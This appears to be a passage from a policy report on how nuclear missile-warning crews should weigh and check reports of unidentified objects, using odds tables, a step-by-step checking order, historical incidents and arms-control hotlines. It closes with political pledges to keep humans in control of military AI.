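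| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 0.01% | 1% |
| One warning, 50 times likelier in an attack | 0.5% | 33% |
| The same, then a second independent warning of equal strength | 20% | 96% |
| One warning, then a negative check that cuts the odds twentyfold | 0.025% | 2.4% |

On an ordinary day, the chance of attack after one fairly good warning is about 1 in 200. That is high enough to justify urgent checks, because a nuclear attack would be terrible, but far too low to justify retaliation. Even two independent warnings would be false alarms four times out of five.

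The second warning is much weaker evidence of an attack if one fault could have produced both warnings. Suppose both pass through the same computer, which would show any real attack on two displays. If half of its false alarms also appear on both displays, the second display only doubles the odds of an attack, and the chance of attack on an ordinary day rises from 0.5% to 1% instead of 20%.

When the software labels an object "unknown", the odds of an attack can rise, fall or stay the same. Suppose it gives that label to 2% of harmless objects. If it also gives it to 2% of attacking missiles, the label doesn't change the odds. If the enemy has many new missiles and the figure for attacking missiles is 10%, the odds rise fivefold, which on an ordinary day takes the chance of attack from 0.01% to 0.05%. If nearly all the enemy's missiles are familiar and the figure is 0.4%, the odds fall to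 a fifth. Nobody has measured this figure in a real nuclear attack, so a supervisor should not treat "unknown" as either "hostile" or "safe".

Political tension belongs in the starting odds, and counting it again as a warning would exaggerate the danger. NORAD once did something close to this. Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of those signs and a single false alarm the other. In the example, that combination gives a 33% chance of attack, so a "high confidence" report would be wrong two times out of three.

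### An order for the checks

No public American procedure seems to cover a real object that nobody can identify. The released instructions and past incidents suggest making checks in the following order, although a crew with enough people should run several at once.

1. Confirm in the raw sensor data that the object is real. Every later step depends on this, and a telephone call may be enough. In the 1980s, NORAD's missile-warning staff called the sensor sites while colleagues checked the satellite catalogue, solar activity and intelligence reports.

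2. Look for faults, running tests and recent software changes. One fault can explain many strange reports, and knowing about it shows which later evidence to distrust. U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022) lists change control for the warning network among the centre's duties, so its crew should be able to find out quickly what has changed. Finding a fault does not prove that the object is false, because a real object can appear while a computer is misbehaving.

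3. Seek dual phenomenology, because a sensor of a different kind is less likely to share the first one's mistake. The supervisor should first check that it could have detected the object yet, which a radar can't do while the object is below its horizon.

4. Establish where the object is going and how much time remains. Software can often estimate a path without identifying the object. The supervisor also needs the latest time at which each precaution would still work. If an object will arrive in 20 minutes and people need 5 minutes to reach shelter, there are 15 minutes for checks before the order has to go out.

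5. Check launch notices and ask the likely owner. This can turn a mystery into a known research rocket or satellite within minutes. The notice must match the object's time, place and direction, because an unrelated test on the same day explains nothing. An owner may also lie or fail to answer, so a reply is only one piece of evidence.

6. Take only precautions that people can reverse. The object will probably turn out to be harmless, and the precaution should then have cost little. Crews can leave a shelter and bombers can return to base, but nobody can recall a land-based missile after launch. After June 1980, SAC decided not to ready its bombers until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or data arrived directly from the sensors, according to a timeline from the National Security Archive.

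7. Pass the uncertainty upward unchanged. Commanders can't weigh a doubt that somebody has removed from the report. The supervisor should say what the sensors detected, what the software could not determine, which checks remain and when the next result is due.

8. Record the case, then correct the software. Engineers need the original sensor data, including data from reports that proved false. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data produced by its own computers, though its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year. Changes should wait until the event is over, and engineers should test them on older cases too, because a fix for one strange object can make the software worse at recognising others.

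The seventh step is probably the hardest to follow. Hayes quotes a rule that the Missile Warning Center should give regional commanders a "worst case" scenario and identify any information it knows to be false. A worst case helps in deciding who should take shelter, but a commander may mistake it for the crew's best judgement, so the report should include both. For instance, a supervisor could say that a satellite and a radar have detected a real object, that it will reach the coast in 18 minutes, that it may be a new type of missile, and that the crew cannot yet rule out a re-entering rocket stage.

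### A slow object

A balloon drifting at 50 mph takes 20 hours to travel 1,000 miles, so the supervisor has time for every check and can repeat any that fail. Pilots who fly past in darkness can return in daylight with a better camera, and staff can ask weather services and hobby groups about missing balloons.

The useful precautions are to keep other aircraft away and keep a sensor on the object. Shooting it down is irreversible and may make it impossible to identify, as happened with the three objects shot down in February 2023. Shooting may still be right if the object endangers air traffic or is approaching a sensitive site, but those reasons depend on its position and behaviour, not on the software's failure to characterise it.

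### An object in orbit

A supervisor usually has hours or days to check an unmatched satellite. Under the 2004 directive, a tracking site sends its observations of an uncorrelated object within five minutes of losing sight of it. Optical sites first mark the object as a "possible" uncorrelated target, then observe it again and mark it as "confirmed" only if it still matches nothing.

The directive also requires repeated evidence before crews declare that a satellite has broken up. Normally two sites must report several pieces. If only one site can observe the orbit, it must report them again on the next pass, though an officer can also rely on the history of similar satellites. Before declaring a breakup, crews must also rule out other explanations, such as two satellites passing close together.

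If the object might hit an American satellite, the command centre's senior staff can contact the owner, even in another country, without going through the usual channels. Moving the satellite out of the way is only partly reversible, because it uses fuel that can't be replaced.

Objects falling out of orbit need extra attention because a warning system can misidentify them as missiles, as may have happened at Mount Hebo in 1979. The directive requires staff to send out predictions from four days to two hours before a large object comes down. The Missile Warning Center gets the object's expected path two hours ahead, so its crew can recognise the object before any alarm.

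### A fast inbound object

The schedule is very different for a missile. Blair's timeline describes an attack by land-based Russian missiles.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust |
| 4 | Warning crews must report their confidence |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
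| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 17 | The president gives an order |
| 27 to 30 | Warheads begin to explode |

The crew therefore has about three minutes between the first detection and its first report. The radar evidence arrives at least six minutes after that, when the president may already be on the line. By minute four, a supervisor can call the sensor site, check for a known fault, estimate the object's path and find out when a radar should detect it, but cannot do all eight steps.

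If the object is still unidentified, the supervisor should say so in the first report and give the time when radar is expected to detect it. Everyone on the call would then know that better evidence is minutes away. Without that information, a president might treat "medium confidence" as the crew's settled view.

A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time, about 9 to 12 minutes between launch and impact according to a 1985 estimate. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the most likely time for an American president to decide whether to launch on warning of such an attack is just over three minutes.

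### Objections to waiting for evidence

A short deadline does not make a weak warning stronger, even if it leaves a crew under attack no time for the checks in this procedure. In the example, the chance of attack after one warning is 0.5% whether the crew has three minutes or three hours. The deadline does change which precautions are worth taking before the crew knows whether the attack is real.

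Hayes describes a policy of "assured" warning, already used for regional missile warning, under which crews report short-range missiles as fast as possible and accept more false reports. Since regional warnings mainly tell people to protect themselves, a false one sends them to a shelter unnecessarily. The same policy would be reckless for a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and it is dangerous for a ship's crew deciding whether to shoot at an aircraft.

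Ships and air-defence batteries are the hardest case. A captain may lose the ship by waiting for a second sensor, or kill friendly pilots by firing too early. The best remedies, such as agreed return routes and working IFF (identification friend or foe), have to be in place beforehand. During the event, the captain can still take a few seconds to ask on an open voice circuit whether anyone can identify the aircraft.

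Another objection is that a real attack might look new. An enemy has good reason to open a war with a weapon nobody has seen, so a crew that dismisses unknown objects could miss the most important one. This is a strong reason not to treat unknown reports as minor, and the supervisor should therefore rank objects by where they are going and how soon they will arrive. An unidentified object heading for a city deserves at least as much attention as a known missile heading for empty ocean. The supervisor still shouldn't assume that every unknown object is a weapon, because most will be harmless.

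A procedure for handling reports of unknown objects cannot help if the software never detects the object. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

Precautions can also frighten an adversary that detects them. Supervisors should therefore begin with steps that outsiders can't easily detect or misread, such as calling in staff, turning a sensor towards the object and sending people to shelter. These steps protect the bombers less than readying them for take-off would. Hart and Goldwater defended readying them in June 1980, and their defence is reasonable when some sensor data support the warning. On 3 June no sensor data did, and under SAC's later rule the crews would have stayed in their barracks.

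### Stray data before a real attack

Hart and Goldwater left open the question of a real attack that follows stray data. The question is serious because a crew looking for a computer fault might dismiss real missiles as more false data. An enemy might even create the false data on purpose.

The odds calculation suggests a way to reduce this danger. If a computer is reporting false missiles, the crew should give little weight to another report from it, but full weight to a detection that arrives by a separate route. The supervisor can assign one group to the fault and another to watch only the independent sensors, because a single group doing both jobs will tend to focus on whichever problem looks more urgent.

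The 2011 instruction contains some useful safeguards of this kind. If a regional warning unit sends a false report, it must cancel it immediately and announce the cancellation on a conference call. If the equipment keeps producing errors, the unit can disable its links to other users until engineers have fixed the problem. Disabling the links stops the false reports but could also block a real one, so somebody has to confirm first that another unit is covering the same area.

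Taking a sensor offline can also cause confusion. According to Blair's earlier account, NORAD worried that an unexplained loss of a sensor might be sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated it as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues describe somewhat similar thinking in Russia. Engineers who disconnect a faulty radar in a crisis should therefore tell every command post first.

The senators also asked how crews should balance checklists against judgement. They thought checklists would be very useful under the enormous pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. SAC's old order to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack shows how a simple checklist can fail.

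A better checklist would tell people what to check, whom to call and what they must not do based on only one source, but leave them to weigh the evidence. Regional warning crews already have a small example in the script for their conference calls, which means they don't have to improvise if someone fails to answer during an attack. The caller says "Nothing Heard", continues down the list and normally tries that person on another line.

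Some safeguards become weaker in a crisis. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning unit must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one. The second press takes very little time, so it seems odd to remove it when an accidental report would do the most harm.

Some training exercises should end with the object still unidentified, so that supervisors practise reporting that they do not know what it is. If every exercise ends with a confirmed attack or an obvious fault, crews will learn to look for one or the other.

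### Launch notices and hotlines

In Article 3 of a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Strategic Command's 2004 directive cites that article as a reason for its re-entry predictions. Staff had to alert the Pentagon when a large or hazardous object might come down over the former Soviet Union, where it could be mistaken for an American missile.

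In 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union added a messaging agreement known as NUCFLASH. By 1977, the White House had a conference call of the same name for reports of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained missile launch or nuclear explosion. In 1987, the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange official notices.

A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and expected impact area. The START I treaty of 1991, which has since expired, extended this requirement to launches that used these missiles to carry objects into space or the upper atmosphere. A notice helps a supervisor because it arrives before anyone is under pressure to identify the object.

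Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the centres can also send messages unrelated to a particular treaty, and that their staff test the line with human contact every two hours. They argue that the centres have proved their worth, but admit that their contribution to reducing risk is hard to measure. Regular testing is valuable because it can reveal before a crisis that nobody is answering.

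These agreements cover only two countries, although several others have nuclear weapons and many others launch rockets. A notice is also useless if it doesn't reach the crew, as happened to Russia's radar operators in 1995. And an enemy could announce a test to disguise an attack, so a supervisor who finds a matching notice should treat an attack as less likely but keep checking.

Hayes recommends that nuclear-armed countries share their warning procedures with one another. He points out that American terms for warning events are largely unknown to adversaries, and in many respects to allies. Canada is an exception because, according to testimony on openparliament.ca, its personnel work at NORAD's consoles and its national command staff join the warning conferences. A country could reasonably keep its detection limits secret and still explain what its terms for an unidentified object mean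 and which precautions do not signal an attack.

### Political promises of human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month, and China's account said that the two countries should keep it "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

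Such promises would rule out a system that launches weapons by itself. They would help a supervisor less when the software reports an unidentified object, because a person can keep full authority and still depend on software for the facts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that AI could speed up decisions so much that people would need AI to keep up.

Governments could make the promise more useful by agreeing on what the person in control must be able to do. At a minimum, supervisors would need the original sensor data and a source of evidence that does not pass through the same software. They would also need permission to report "unknown" instead of choosing a threat level the evidence does not support.
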